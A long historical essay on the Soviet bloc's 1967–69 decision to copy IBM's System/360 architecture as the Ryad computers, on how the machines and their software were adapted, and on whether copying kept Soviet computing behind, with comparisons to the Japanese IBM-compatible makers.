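# The Soviet decision to clone the IBM System/360, and what it says about catching up by copying

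## What did the Soviet Union decide to copy, and why?

Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies in Comecon, the economic organisation of the communist countries, decided to build one family of mainframe computers to the design of the American IBM System/360. They chose this over a Soviet design and over British or West German designs whose makers were offering to help. They called the family Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series", and later also the Unified System, or ES EVM.

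IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and its first machines appeared in 1965. Until then, a customer who outgrew a computer often had to replace the programs too, because the bigger machine followed different rules. For the System/360, IBM first defined a single architecture, the parts of a computer's design that programs depend on: the instructions, the data formats, and the conventions for input and output. It then built cheap slow models and expensive fast ones that all followed this architecture, so a program written for one would run on another without changes, even though their circuits differed.

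That separation made the System/360 unusually easy to imitate, at least in principle. Engineers could build a machine to the same architecture with quite different circuits, and if they followed the architecture exactly, IBM's programs would run on it too. The programs were more valuable than the hardware. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, estimates that the System/360's operating systems, the software that manages the machine and runs all other programs, took thousands of man-years to develop, more labour than the hardware.

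The history by Boris Malinovsky, a computer designer in Kiev, gives the side of the men who lost the argument, above all the designer Bashir Rameev. On the winning side, V. K. Levin, who led the 1967 pilot project, defends the choice in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, and V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, who ran the Minsk design team and later the whole programme, defends it in the museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Historians have recently begun to check these memoirs against declassified party and government files, which fully support neither side.

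### Soviet computers before Ryad

In the mid-1960s twenty-six Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers or computer parts, by Przhijalkovskiy's count, and more than thirty plants were making them. The BESM, Ural, Minsk, Vesna, M-220, Razdan, Nairi and Dnepr lines had no common standards. The BESM-6 used six-bit characters and the Minsk-32 used seven-bit ones, while IBM used eight bits, so even data was hard to move between the Soviet lines, let alone programs.

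The BESM-6 was the leading Soviet scientific computer. Sergei Lebedev's Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering in Moscow designed it with transistors and diodes, and a state commission accepted it in 1967. Kuzminskiy notes that people often compare it to the 1604 and 3600 from the American firm Control Data, though its hardware and software were original. Przhijalkovskiy rates its performance as equal to that of a planned Ryad model meant to run 500,000 operations a second on the Gibson mix, a weighting of instruction types then common in the West. Soviet plants made only 17 BESM-6s in 1971, compared with 450 of the less powerful Minsk-32, and customers complained that the BESM-6's memory of 32,000 words was half what they needed.

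The Ural-11, Ural-14 and Ural-16, which Rameev designed in Penza, were the closest the Soviet Union had to a family of compatible computers. Malinovsky says Rameev drafted the series a year and a half before the comparable publication on the System/360, and believes he had the idea independently of IBM. Levin agrees that the Urals came closest to the concept. Przhijalkovskiy objects that the models were only partly compatible and that the fastest managed only 100,000 operations a second.

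Officials knew the country was behind. In the mid-1960s, a commission of the State Committee on Science and Technology found that the Soviet Union had about one seventeenth as many computers as the United States, and that its equipment was ten times less reliable. Tikhonov (2023) reports the commission's findings in *Развитие электронной вычислительной техники в СССР и ведущих капиталистических странах*, drawing on Central Committee papers and an earlier history. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that the country lagged by a factor of 22 in the number of computers produced and 65 in their power. The historian Valery Shilov warns in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA* that believers in a "golden age" of Soviet computing before the clones tend to exaggerate.

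Software was the weakest part. In September 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, the academician who headed the state's commission on computing, told the State Committee that the country's stock of programs stood at about the American level of 1960. The act Dorodnitsyn had signed approving the Ural software credited Rameev's team with an original operating system and excellent documentation, so Levin goes too far when he writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously attempting original system software. But the Urals had few programs to run on that operating system, as even Malinovsky grants.

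### From the plan of 1966 to the decree of December 1967

Planners wrote the new family into the state economic plan for 1966. The plan called for the Ministry of the Radio Industry to have a pilot project by the end of 1967 for a series of machines with speeds from 10,000 to 1 million operations a second, common microelectronics and compatible programming systems. Levin credits the wording, which doesn't mention IBM, to Mikhail Sulim, who headed the ministry's computer directorate.

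The job went first to Lebedev's institute, which responded in 1966 with a document of about fifty pages. Its scientists credited the System/360 with being a compatible family with new circuits, but they were sceptical about its structure and about the idea of software compatibility across a range of machines. The ministry concluded that they did not want the job, and it was probably right. According to Levin, the leading designers were all busy getting their current computers into production, and each thought his own could be developed much further. Lebedev did have a proposal, which Malinovsky describes as a family of small and medium machines plus a separate supercomputer. Lebedev wanted the supercomputer kept separate because he thought the fastest computers needed a different structure.

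On 27 January 1967 (Malinovsky gives the 26th), a joint commission of the Academy and the State Committee met under Dorodnitsyn. The participants argued mostly about whether to reproduce the System/360 exactly or improve on it. Improving it appealed to designers, who each had their own changes in mind. But the reason for copying was to run programs written for IBM's machines, and these would not run reliably on a machine that was merely similar. The commission recommended keeping the architecture unchanged so that Ryad could use IBM software that was "already produced and, presumably, available". Przhijalkovskiy remembers practically unanimous support and no alternative proposal. Malinovsky names one dissenter, the Kiev cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov, who was happy to learn from foreign experience but opposed copying a whole system that was already several years old.

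A directive of 22 February assigned the project to the Moscow design bureau where Levin worked, with the Institute of Applied Mathematics as its software partner. Levin had six months and was told to follow the System/360. But he recalls that Sulim and the State Committee were then more interested in a partnership with French companies, because President de Gaulle's independent line made France seem easier to work with than the United States. The French never made a usable proposal. By the summer Levin's team had seven volumes describing four compatible models, the R-20, R-100, R-500 and R-2000, whose numbers roughly gave their speeds in thousands of operations a second.

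Rameev and Glushkov tried to stop the copying of the System/360. In October 1967 they wrote to the ministry that it would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s, and that it would exclude everything Soviet designers had learned. They wanted a unified family of computers on a Soviet architecture that took foreign work into account.

The Council of Ministers issued resolution No. 1180-420 on 30 December 1967. Przhijalkovskiy remembers it for assigning the R-20 to Minsk, the R-100 to Yerevan, and the two larger models to NITsEVT, a new research centre in Moscow. Much of the literature remembers it as the moment when the government gave up on Soviet computers. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), for instance, treats it as a vote to divert resources from domestic research to foreign licences and hardware.

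The decree's text became available to researchers only in 2025, and it does not support that reading. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) examined it in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* and found a plan to build more Soviet computers. The government wanted 4,291 machines in three years. The radio ministry alone was to build 800 in 1970, all of existing types such as the BESM-6, Ural and Minsk, and dozens of plants were to be built or expanded. Officials were to seek foreign licences for advanced peripheral devices and the equipment to manufacture them, not for complete computers. Bodrova and colleagues still believe that copying later displaced the Soviet lines, but that is a separate claim. They cite a Central Committee file, not the decree, for the link between Ryad and IBM's design. The papers that officials drew up while preparing the decree remain closed.

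A sequel, *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026), describes three options the leadership had been weighing beforehand: put everything into Soviet designs, buy modern foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences that came with documentation, equipment and software. Licences looked cheapest and quickest, and the radio ministry's arguments for them were persuasive. This agrees with a passage in Malinovsky's book, which says that planners set such short deadlines because they assumed leading Western firms would sign contracts and share their expertise legally. If so, the government settled in 1967 on compatibility with IBM plus a good deal of bought help, and copying without help was what remained after the deals fell through.

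### The Comecon countries join

Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany joined the project during 1968. In August, according to Malinovsky, all of them except East Germany approved general technical principles for the new machines. Under these principles, the machines would be "analogous" to the System/360, the British ICL System 4 or the West German Siemens 4004, but could depart from the model. The East Germans had already begun to copy a System/360 and wanted an exact match.

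The three foreign designs were closely related. ICL and Siemens both built theirs under licence from the American firm RCA, whose Spectra 70 followed IBM's architecture in its ordinary instructions but differed in the privileged ones, which only the operating system may use, for example to control input and output. The delegations quickly agreed on the ordinary instructions but not on the privileged ones, and a special meeting in November 1968 failed to settle the disagreement. An ordinary program could run on either kind of machine but an operating system could not, so the choice of privileged instructions would also determine whose operating system the delegates got.

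According to Przhijalkovskiy, the council of chief designers, one from each country, accepted the IBM architecture at its first session on 7–9 January 1969. In April it adopted the technical requirements for the first series. Malinovsky writes that the council decided on an exact match at the April session, and that Bulgaria, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia objected. Przhijalkovskiy writes that most participants were in favour, but that Hungary offered an architecture of its own, Czechoslovakia insisted on the privileged instructions of the System 4 and the Siemens 4004, and each ended up building a model that was incompatible with the rest. Separately from the designers' choice of architecture, the governments signed an agreement to develop and produce computers jointly, which Przhijalkovskiy mentions without a date.

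### The attempt to switch in 1969

Rameev had meanwhile joined NITsEVT as a deputy chief designer. In August and September 1969, during a state inspection of the project, he proposed basing it on ICL and Siemens computers instead of IBM's. Sulim, by now a deputy minister, backed him. Talks with ICL had been going on since a memorandum of April 1968. ICL wanted an ally against IBM, and was prepared to hand over full documentation of the System 4's hardware and software, send specialists, and jointly develop the next generation of computers.

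The decisive meeting took place at the radio ministry on 18 December 1969. Rameev took the notes, which Malinovsky prints. He was a party to the dispute, but his notes include some strong arguments from his opponents. Sulim estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 man-years, or a little over three years for 700 people. Przhijalkovskiy replied that his team already had design documents for 7,000 units and that switching would cause a delay of a year to a year and a half. He said it was time to stop vacillating. Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, put the delay at up to two years, distrusted the British, and claimed that every developer except Rameev was against ICL.

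Dorodnitsyn, who had chaired the commission that chose IBM in 1967, now argued for ICL. He expected IBM's operating system to take at least four years to master. Lebedev also preferred ICL, as did Rakovsky of the state planning committee, although Rakovsky warned of political trouble with East Germany. Mikhail Shura-Bura of the Institute of Applied Mathematics thought IBM's system software was better. Keldysh wanted to put off working with ICL until the next generation of machines. The minister, Valery Kalmykov, listed the advantages of both courses, then ruled out ICL and decided that the Soviets would ask the East Germans for more help instead.

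Sulim and Rameev left their posts. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both describe this decision as "final", and it confirmed a choice that the commission had recommended in January 1967 and the chief designers had adopted in 1969. Malinovsky dates the ministry's formal approval to a few months later. Tikhonov, following an earlier history, dates the turn to American models to 1966 and says the State Committee chose both IBM and DEC, the American maker of small computers. That is hard to reconcile with Levin's recollection that small computers attracted official interest only after 1970.

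### How good were the reasons?

Much of the case for copying IBM would also have supported borrowing from another foreign firm. Dorodnitsyn judged that Soviet software was where American software had been in 1960. If so, any foreign system with a working library would have helped, and Dorodnitsyn himself ended up supporting ICL. Levin makes a similar argument about architecture. Soviet designers had little practical experience of how customers used computers, so a new architecture of their own would have been a theoretical exercise, whereas large firms in several countries had converged on the same idea. This argument is persuasive against the proposal that Rameev and Glushkov made in 1967, but it hardly weakens the one that Rameev made in 1969.

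IBM was especially attractive because of the size of its software library and the amount of published material about it. CIA analysts also thought that the planners had picked the System/360 because it was a successful mass-produced data-handling computer and because they hoped to use its programs. Levin recalls that translated IBM programming manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops. He believes that IBM did not mind a Soviet replica, because it hurt ICL and Siemens in markets that were closed to IBM anyway.

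According to Przhijalkovskiy, the Institute of Applied Mathematics calculated that System/360 programs took up between a third and two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on the BESM-6 or the Vesna. This saving mattered because the BESM-6 was short of memory. It is unclear which programs the institute compared, which matters because it was among the firmest supporters of IBM. However, its mathematicians had worked on the Vesna themselves, so they were not outsiders to that project.

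The critics' strongest argument was the lack of documentation. The United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, and computers were among the most tightly controlled items, so IBM could not help. Malinovsky writes that the Soviet side had only incomplete papers on IBM's software, obtained by espionage, and could buy the machines only through intermediaries. Levin's bookshop manuals did not solve this problem, because they explained how to use the system, not how it was built. Levin himself concedes that his colleagues' first study of the System/360 produced a list of missing documents, and that everyone understood the work could not go on without real IBM computers.

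Przhijalkovskiy told the December meeting that the smaller of IBM's two operating systems could be working by 1971. According to his own history, customers began receiving both in 1973. Dorodnitsyn's estimate of four years was more accurate, and the delay that the designers feared from a switch to ICL seems less serious compared with four years.

Lebedev had told the meeting that IBM's architecture would not scale to very large machines. He had a point about the fastest scientific computers, since Control Data's 6600, which Soviet specialists in high-performance computing admired, was not an IBM design. But Ryad was mainly for computing centres and administration, and Lebedev's institute went on building its own supercomputers outside the programme. He also warned more broadly that copying would lead to promising Soviet work being wound down. Tikhonov found this warning in a letter from Lebedev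 to the Central Committee, so his admirers did not invent it later.

The European offer also had weaknesses. According to Levin, the government explored licences from ICL and Siemens until the end of 1969, and their prices were lower than IBM's, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time. Britain also belonged to CoCom, which limited what ICL could promise, although Cappiello finds that by 1967 America's allies had lost patience with the restrictions. Levin adds, correctly, that the European companies later fell further behind IBM, but nobody involved in the decision could have known that in 1969, and a large Soviet partnership might have changed ICL's prospects a little.

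Both camps distort the story of the 1969 dispute. A minister and the president of the Academy sat through it and a deputy minister resigned over it, yet Levin calls it a personal affair among a few people that made no real difference to the project. Malinovsky writes as though administrators had simply overruled the country's computer scientists and refused to rely on Soviet talent. But Lebedev, Dorodnitsyn and Sulim attended and argued their case, and Shura-Bura, a serious figure, was on the other side. By then nobody in Rameev's notes was arguing for a purely Soviet architecture. The choice was between an American design without its maker's help and a closely related design with help.

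Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, are closer to Malinovsky's view. From the declassified files, they conclude that by 1967 the leadership had accepted its experts' advice that earlier efforts to speed up Soviet computing had failed. In their account, it then took the familiar course of borrowing and ignored the other options that leading scientists had proposed. They blame ministries that looked after their own interests and a leadership that did not grasp how important computers would become. The first criticism fits the events of December 1969, when the people who had 7,000 finished drawings and an East German partner argued for the course on which they had already spent two years. The second is harder to accept, because the government had just ordered dozens of computer factories.

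## How was the copying done, and what could not be copied?

Ryad's designers had agreed to reproduce the features of the System/360 that were visible to programs, but they had to build the rest of the machine from what Soviet and East European factories could make. The fullest account of how they did this is the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), a secret study based partly on examining an actual circuit board. The agency's analysts admitted they knew too little about Ryad's internal logic to compare it in detail with IBM's.

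The first four models compatible with the System/360 were these:

| Model | Designed in | Development completed | Speed (thousand operations a second) | Rough IBM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 1971 | 20 | 360/30 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 1972 | 70 | 360/40 |
| ES-1040 | Karl-Marx-Stadt, East Germany | 1973 | 250 | 360/50 |
| ES-1050 | Moscow | 1973 | 450 | 360/65 |

The dates and speeds are from Przhijalkovskiy's history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, and the IBM counterparts are from the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

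### Instructions and microprograms

Ryad's designers copied IBM's instruction set and data formats unchanged, including the eight-bit byte. Another Soviet ministry had already tried this with two computers announced in 1968, the M-2000 and M-3000, but the attempt failed. The American researcher Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, blames inexperience and inadequate circuits.

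An instruction set specifies the result of each instruction but leaves the method to the machine's designers. To add two numbers, for example, a machine must fetch them, move them through its circuits and store the sum. Most System/360 models did this with microprograms, sequences of elementary steps held in a special memory. IBM had written its microprograms for hybrid circuits, which combined separate components in one small package, while Ryad used monolithic integrated circuits, which have the whole circuit on a single chip. The two kinds of circuit ran at different speeds, so a sequence timed for IBM's hardware was practically useless on Ryad's.

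CIA analysts had some evidence that the ES-1020 at first used IBM's microprograms directly, and suspected this caused its early failures. The first customers needed a software developer to rewrite the programs controlling the channels, which carry data between the processor and devices such as disks and printers. According to Goodman, the machines were back at the Minsk plant for redesign within two months of the first small batch.

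The designers ended up writing new microprograms for the microprogrammed Ryad models. Analysts inferred from the machines' timings that Ryad did arithmetic by different methods from IBM's, and they found no Ryad model that exactly matched an IBM one in arithmetic and storage. Rewriting could also introduce mistakes. Hungarian specialists tried and failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020.

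### Chips

Most models used chips from the 155 series, also called Logika-2, which the Soviet electronics industry modelled on the 7400 series from the American firm Texas Instruments. The two series matched pin for pin, and the first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. The factories then had trouble with one transistor that tends to saturate in this type of circuit, which makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to precise spots on the chip. Soviet engineers added another transistor to the circuit instead, probably because their factories could not control the manufacturing process finely enough to copy the American method.

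Przhijalkovskiy, who had reason to defend Soviet work, says that the Soviet 155 series of chips performed half as well as the Texas Instruments original and lacked its more densely packed circuits. In the second part of his history for the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, he compares Soviet models with the ES-1032, which a team in Wrocław, Poland, built to the same architecture with genuine Texas Instruments chips. The ES-1032's processor, memory and channels fitted into one cabinet, while those of the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. The ES-1032 ran at 180,000 operations a second and needed 23 kilovolt-amperes. The ES-1033 was slightly faster, at 200,000 operations a second, but needed 40 kilovolt-amperes.

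Besides using different chips, the Poles used multilayer circuit boards and semiconductor memory, whereas the Soviet models stored data in ferrite cores, tiny magnetic rings. These are all differences in components, and the architecture was the same, so the comparison is good evidence for Przhijalkovskiy's view that components decided how good a Ryad machine was. He regrets that Soviet officials went on arguing about architecture. Their rules banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so they had to amend the programme's documents to admit the Polish machine.

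Przhijalkovskiy adds that the chemical industry could not reliably produce the plastic needed to seal the chips, and that many chips failed inside the computers' ventilated cabinets.

### The ES-1040 and the ES-1050

The ES-1020 and ES-1030 used simple two-sided boards with up to 24 chips each. The designers of the two larger machines put up to 72 chips on each multilayer board, with very different results.

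East Germany had secretly acquired an IBM computer, or its main components. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), East German engineers dismantled and measured the parts, and needed at least 7,000 man-years to bring the ES-1040 to the production prototype stage. The CIA thought East Germany was trying to duplicate the hardware completely, while the Soviet Union copied mainly the architecture.

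The East Germans seem to have used their dismantled IBM parts to understand the machine, and then built much of the ES-1040 their own way. The ES-1040 board described in the CIA's 1980 study had six layers and about 68 chips, and did not appear to be a copy of any Western board. The processor could queue up to six instructions, look ahead in the program and overlap its memory operations, a combination that no single IBM model offered. Still, an unmodified IBM operating system loaded into an ES-1040 ran application programs without any problems. An American computer manufacturer that examined the model found it highly reliable.

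The analysts credited East German craftsmanship and access to technology from West Germany. They also thought the dense boards were overengineered and expensive to make.

In Moscow, the designers of the ES-1050 used emitter-coupled logic, a faster type of circuit that uses more power and gives off a lot of heat. IBM had not needed it for the comparable Model 65. The analysts suspected the designers had little choice because Soviet factories could not make ordinary circuits run fast enough. The ES-1050 was still much slower than any American computer built with emitter-coupled logic.

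The ES-1050's circuit boards had twelve layers, where American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components. Adding layers increases the number of boards a factory has to discard. Western publications had praised multilayer boards highly, and the analysts suspected that the Soviet designers did not realize how much American enthusiasm had since cooled. If so, they had copied an idea from the literature before Western factories had shown that it was practical. Some ES-1050s reportedly worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation. Przhijalkovskiy's completion date of 1973 therefore calls for some caution, especially as the CIA still regarded the model as under development in 1975.

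### Operating systems

Programmers could reuse much more of IBM's operating systems than of its microprograms. DOS ES had all the major features of IBM's DOS/360, and OS ES had those of the more powerful OS/360. Their commands and messages stayed in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

Western experts nevertheless judged that adapting IBM's software took about as long as IBM had taken to develop it. According to the CIA, the programmers ran into many small differences between Ryad and IBM hardware, and young programmers found it tedious to translate somebody else's code and manuals. They also had little experience of assembling and testing such large systems, which is hard to learn from documents. The estimate undermines the hope that IBM's software would be a shortcut, but it covers only elapsed time, so copying may still have saved labour.

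The adapted systems did not immediately make IBM's library of application programs usable. In 1977 the CIA reported that most IBM programs needed changes before they would run on Soviet Ryads, whose operating system was not an exact duplicate of IBM's. Many needed more memory or disk space than the machines had, and some were written for American institutions. Most of the programs in use were older Minsk-32 programs rewritten for Ryad.

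The 1980 analysts concluded that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped Ryad's developers more than captured hardware had. The Soviets could read the published manuals and, because they legally owned some IBM systems, take part in SHARE, the main IBM users' group. Goodman's distinction between a technology and its products helps explain why information mattered more. A technology is the knowledge needed to design, make and use something, and a finished computer reveals only part of that knowledge.

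Programmers still needed real machines to work on. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that they travelled to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that the Moscow centre started up a second-hand System/360 in 1971.

### A standard or a copy?

Levin rejects the charge of "direct copying". He argues that compatibility meant adopting a standard that much of the world already used, and that Ryad reproduced only the architecture, which patents did not cover. Soviet engineers did the technical work themselves and protected it with their own inventors' certificates. He adds that other industries and countries have often done the same.

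Przhijalkovskiy is largely right about the processors. The new microprograms and the ES-1040's unusual logic are what one would expect from engineers implementing a shared specification. He points out that Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also began producing IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s.

The defence is weaker for the chips and fails for the operating systems. Even Przhijalkovskiy, who says the first Ryad models had patent clearance, makes an exception for the Logika-2 chips. The programmers of DOS ES and OS ES adapted IBM's own programs rather than writing new systems to an IBM standard, and the CIA found no significant improvements in the result.

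### Dividing the work

Mikhail Rakovsky, who chaired the intergovernmental commission for Ryad, told the press that the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. The entire American computer industry employed about 172,000 people in 1972, according to the CIA.

Soviet factories made about 80 per cent of the Ryads produced in 1971–75. Bulgaria built ES-1020s, specialised in disk and tape storage, and began 14 new plants in the hope of large Soviet orders. East Germany built the ES-1040. Planners expected Poland to become a major producer of the ES-1030, but by the end of 1975 it had made only a prototype and preferred its own ODRA computers, built under British licence. Hungary and Czechoslovakia produced the barely compatible models they had held out for in the 1968 talks. The partners' industries were small, but Goodman thinks they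 were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet one because they had more contact with the West. Przhijalkovskiy remembers that the work went well when the countries could divide it into separate parts, and that attempts to combine specialists from several countries in one team mostly failed.

In January 1969 the council of chief designers gave military inspectors from the Soviet Ministry of Defence final control over the designs. The ministry required all Ryad equipment to withstand shocks of 15 g, fifteen times the force of gravity, along every axis. Przhijalkovskiy says that this made the machines heavier and more expensive, and that the inspection rules lengthened testing and hampered exchanges with foreign partners. The ministry bought at most 20 per cent of the output, so civilian customers bore most of the extra cost.

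Levin defends the military standards as a proven way to make machines reliable and recalls no serious objections to them. Przhijalkovskiy recalls sharp criticism from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Minsk design centre, which he ran. Levin also concedes that the finished machines were not very reliable, which weakens his case. Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of what the standards cost. An ES-1030 sold for about 900,000 rubles in 1973, nearly three times as much as a Minsk-32, but the CIA attributed the high price to prototype production.

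### The delays of the 1970s

The planners had wanted series production to start in 1970. In August 1973 the CIA judged the programme to be at least three years late and expected only a few hundred machines in 1975. That forecast was too pessimistic. The CIA later estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies made 886 Ryads in 1975, up from 10 in 1971, although its figures for 1975 were the least certain.

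Total output for 1971–75 was about 1,700 machines, which the CIA estimated was 10 to 15 per cent of what the planners had expected. The planners never published a target, so the CIA relied partly on a hint from Rakovsky that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available, a figure closer to a boast than a plan. The machines also missed their technical goals. Typical memories were only a quarter of the size first specified, partly because the factories had to use ferrite cores 0.8 millimetres across instead of 0.6, and the larger cores needed more power and gave off more heat.

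Shortages of parts explain much of the delay. The CIA calculated in 1973 that building 3,000 of the smaller Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. Soviet factories had made 30 to 40 million in 1972 for all purposes, and the military had priority for the better ones. The computers would also need 10,000 disk units, of which Soviet output was negligible. Workers wired the computers' back panels by hand and tested subassemblies with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, while most Western factories used computerised equipment.

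The Soviet Union bought some of the production technology it lacked from abroad, including American etching machines, British drilling machines and, reportedly, two complete French factories for circuit boards. Peripherals such as disks, tapes and printers remained the weakest part of Ryad. Its card readers were slow, for example, though Goodman notes that the earlier equipment was worse and that some older readers had crushed the cards.

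## Did copying cause the lasting lag?

The claim that copying caused the lasting lag is almost as old as the project. Kuzminskiy quotes the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who recalled saying at a 1969 NATO conference that the Soviet copying of the System/360 was a great American victory in the Cold War. In *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, Leese (2023) writes that the Soviets gave up most of their independent computer development once they could buy or steal Western technology. If this claim is right, the lag should have grown after the switch to copying, and original Soviet designs should have kept up better than the copies.

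### How far behind was Ryad?

The usual measure is the delivery lag, the years between the leader's first delivery of a product and the follower's first delivery of an equivalent. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the lag at seven to eight years for the first Ryads and the same for Ryad-2, the second generation, which followed IBM's System/370, the successor to the System/360. It added about four years to allow for quantity, quality and performance for the money, which mattered more to ordinary users than the date of the first delivery.

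Their estimates for other products, as of late 1984, varied widely:

| Product | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memories | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7–8 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| High-performance disks | about 10 |
| Tape drives | 18 |

The Soviets copied minicomputers more closely than mainframes, yet their minicomputers were less far behind. The SM-3 and SM-4 ran programs from the American firm DEC without any changes. The minicomputer lag may have shrunk, from five years for the early SM-4 to three for the SM-5, although the analysts weren't sure which DEC model the SM-5 followed.

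In 1980 the CIA forecast that the mainframe lag would grow. It put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. The 1985 estimates don't show whether the forecast was right, because most of the Ryad-2 models were already in production or under development in 1980, and computers in use are older than the newest ones on sale. The CIA still expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies by 1986.

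The gap in performance can widen even if the lag in years stays constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader doubles the performance of its computers every two years and the follower delivers the same computers 7.5 years later. The leader's newest machine is then about 13 times as fast as the follower's (2 to the power of 7.5/2). When the follower reaches 1 million operations a second, the leader is at 13 million, 12 million ahead. After another 7.5 years, the follower is at 13 million and the leader is at 181 million, 168 million ahead. Adding the CIA's extra four years to the lag would raise the ratio from 13 to about 54.

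A follower has to improve as fast as the leader just to keep the lag constant. By the CIA's dates, Ryad's builders did this from one generation to the next, which is hard to call stagnation. But to catch up, they would have had to improve faster than IBM.

The lag was shorter before Ryad. Goodman notes that the first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM of 1951, came two years after the British EDSAC and one year after the first American machines of its type. He thinks the real counterpart of Rameev's Urals, which entered production in 1965, was IBM's 1400 series of 1960–61. That is a lag of four or five years. The M-220, a transistor computer of late 1964, came six years after the first large commercial transistor computer in the United States.

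By these dates, the lag grew after the switch to copying, from 4–6 years to 7–8. This supports the critics' case but doesn't settle it, because the comparisons are rough and the System/360 was a far bigger undertaking than the 1400 series. The lag had also grown between 1951 and 1965, when Soviet engineers were mostly designing their own machines.

### The lock-in argument

The argument that copying locked in the lag has four premises:

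1. A copier can start only when the leader has shipped.
2. Copying takes time.
3. Compatibility commits the copier's later models to the leader's path, because leaving it would strand the customers' programs.
4. Copying draws people and factories away from original design.

Waiting, copying and staying compatible would be enough to keep a copier permanently behind. The lag would grow only if the copier also got slower, perhaps because its engineers had lost the skill of designing their own computers.

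In its 1980 forecast, the CIA addressed the third premise, arguing that the Soviet bloc had committed its future general-purpose computers to IBM's architecture, and that they would grow closer to IBM's in design but arrive later and later. Five years later, however, the CIA did not include copying in its list of reasons for the Soviet lag. It described using IBM's design as a low-risk decision that had saved much of the cost of research and software.

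### Waiting and copying

A company that copies only an architecture can start before the leader ships anything. IBM published a manual defining the System/360's architecture. RCA announced its largely compatible Spectra 70 eight months after IBM announced the System/360, before the first System/360s had appeared. RCA's circuits were also more advanced than IBM's.

A good part of the lag came from the Soviet Union's delay in deciding to adopt IBM's architecture. The first Ryads appeared seven years after the first System/360s. The commission recommended the architecture about two years into that period, and the chief designers adopted it about two years later, though some design work went on in the meantime.

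The time spent choosing an architecture can't explain the second generation's lag, which was just as long, because nobody had to choose one again. The first generation's late start probably delayed the second. In the mid-1970s Soviet plants were busy with improved versions of the first Ryads, and the CIA thought that investment in a generation of computers took about seven years to pay off, in the East as in the West.

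How long copying takes also depends on who does it. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor, but the Soviet versions appeared four to seven years after the originals. Obtaining the chip and getting a factory to produce it presumably took the rest of the time.

### The Japanese copies

Shigeru Takahashi, who helped start Hitachi's business in IBM-compatible mainframes, wrote a history of these machines, *プラグコンパティブル・メインフレームの盛衰（1）* (2003). Hitachi decided in June 1964 to make its next series fully compatible with the System/360. But it depended on designs from RCA, whose machines could not run IBM's operating system. RCA left the computer business in 1971, and in October of that year Hitachi and Fujitsu agreed to build a joint series using the System/370 architecture.

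Fujitsu had also invested in a new American company run by Gene Amdahl, one of the architects of the System/360. When the company ran short of money, Fujitsu took over the manufacturing. They finished their first computer, the 470/V6, in October 1974, about two years after IBM announced the model it was meant to beat. In the next two years the company delivered almost half as many comparable machines as IBM did.

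Fujitsu's own version, the M-190 of 1975, was the first mainframe in the world to use large-scale integrated circuits throughout, according to the *Brief History* from the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. The society ranks the Fujitsu and Hitachi models of 1981 among the fastest mainframes in the world. Takahashi writes that by the late 1980s, all the IBM-compatible mainframes from IBM's competitors were originally Hitachi or Fujitsu products. TIME later reported Fujitsu's claim that its largest new computer could run 600 million instructions a second, against an estimated 210 million for IBM's.

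The Japanese companies still had to follow IBM's architecture. When IBM extended it in 1981, both did the same. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, the makers of compatible mainframes gave up when IBM announced a new architecture in 2000. They had followed IBM's designs for a quarter of a century, and for much of that time their hardware was as good as IBM's or better.

Japan's example therefore shows that a copier doesn't have to stay behind. Copying could still have done harm in the Soviet Union, because Japanese companies had advantages that Ryad's builders lacked. They could work with American companies and one of IBM's best designers, and had to compete for customers at home and abroad. The Japanese government also protected their home market until the mid-1970s and budgeted 57 billion yen over five years for developing new computers.

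### Following IBM's path

Compatibility limited what Ryad's designers could do. One example is virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer has by keeping part of the data on disk. The CIA thought that the designers could have added it to the first Ryads in their own way, but IBM's operating systems would not have run on the result. They instead introduced it IBM's way in Ryad-2. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into secret microprograms, which made the systems harder to copy.

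Levin's example is more damaging because he is defending the project. Networks that combined SM-4 minicomputers with Ryads worked much better than the cumbersome ones engineers had built before. But they did not fit the established pattern of adapting IBM's software, and NITsEVT, the centre in charge of Ryad, showed no interest in them. By his account, Ryads that could serve many interactive terminals appeared only in 1985–87, when personal computers were already arriving.

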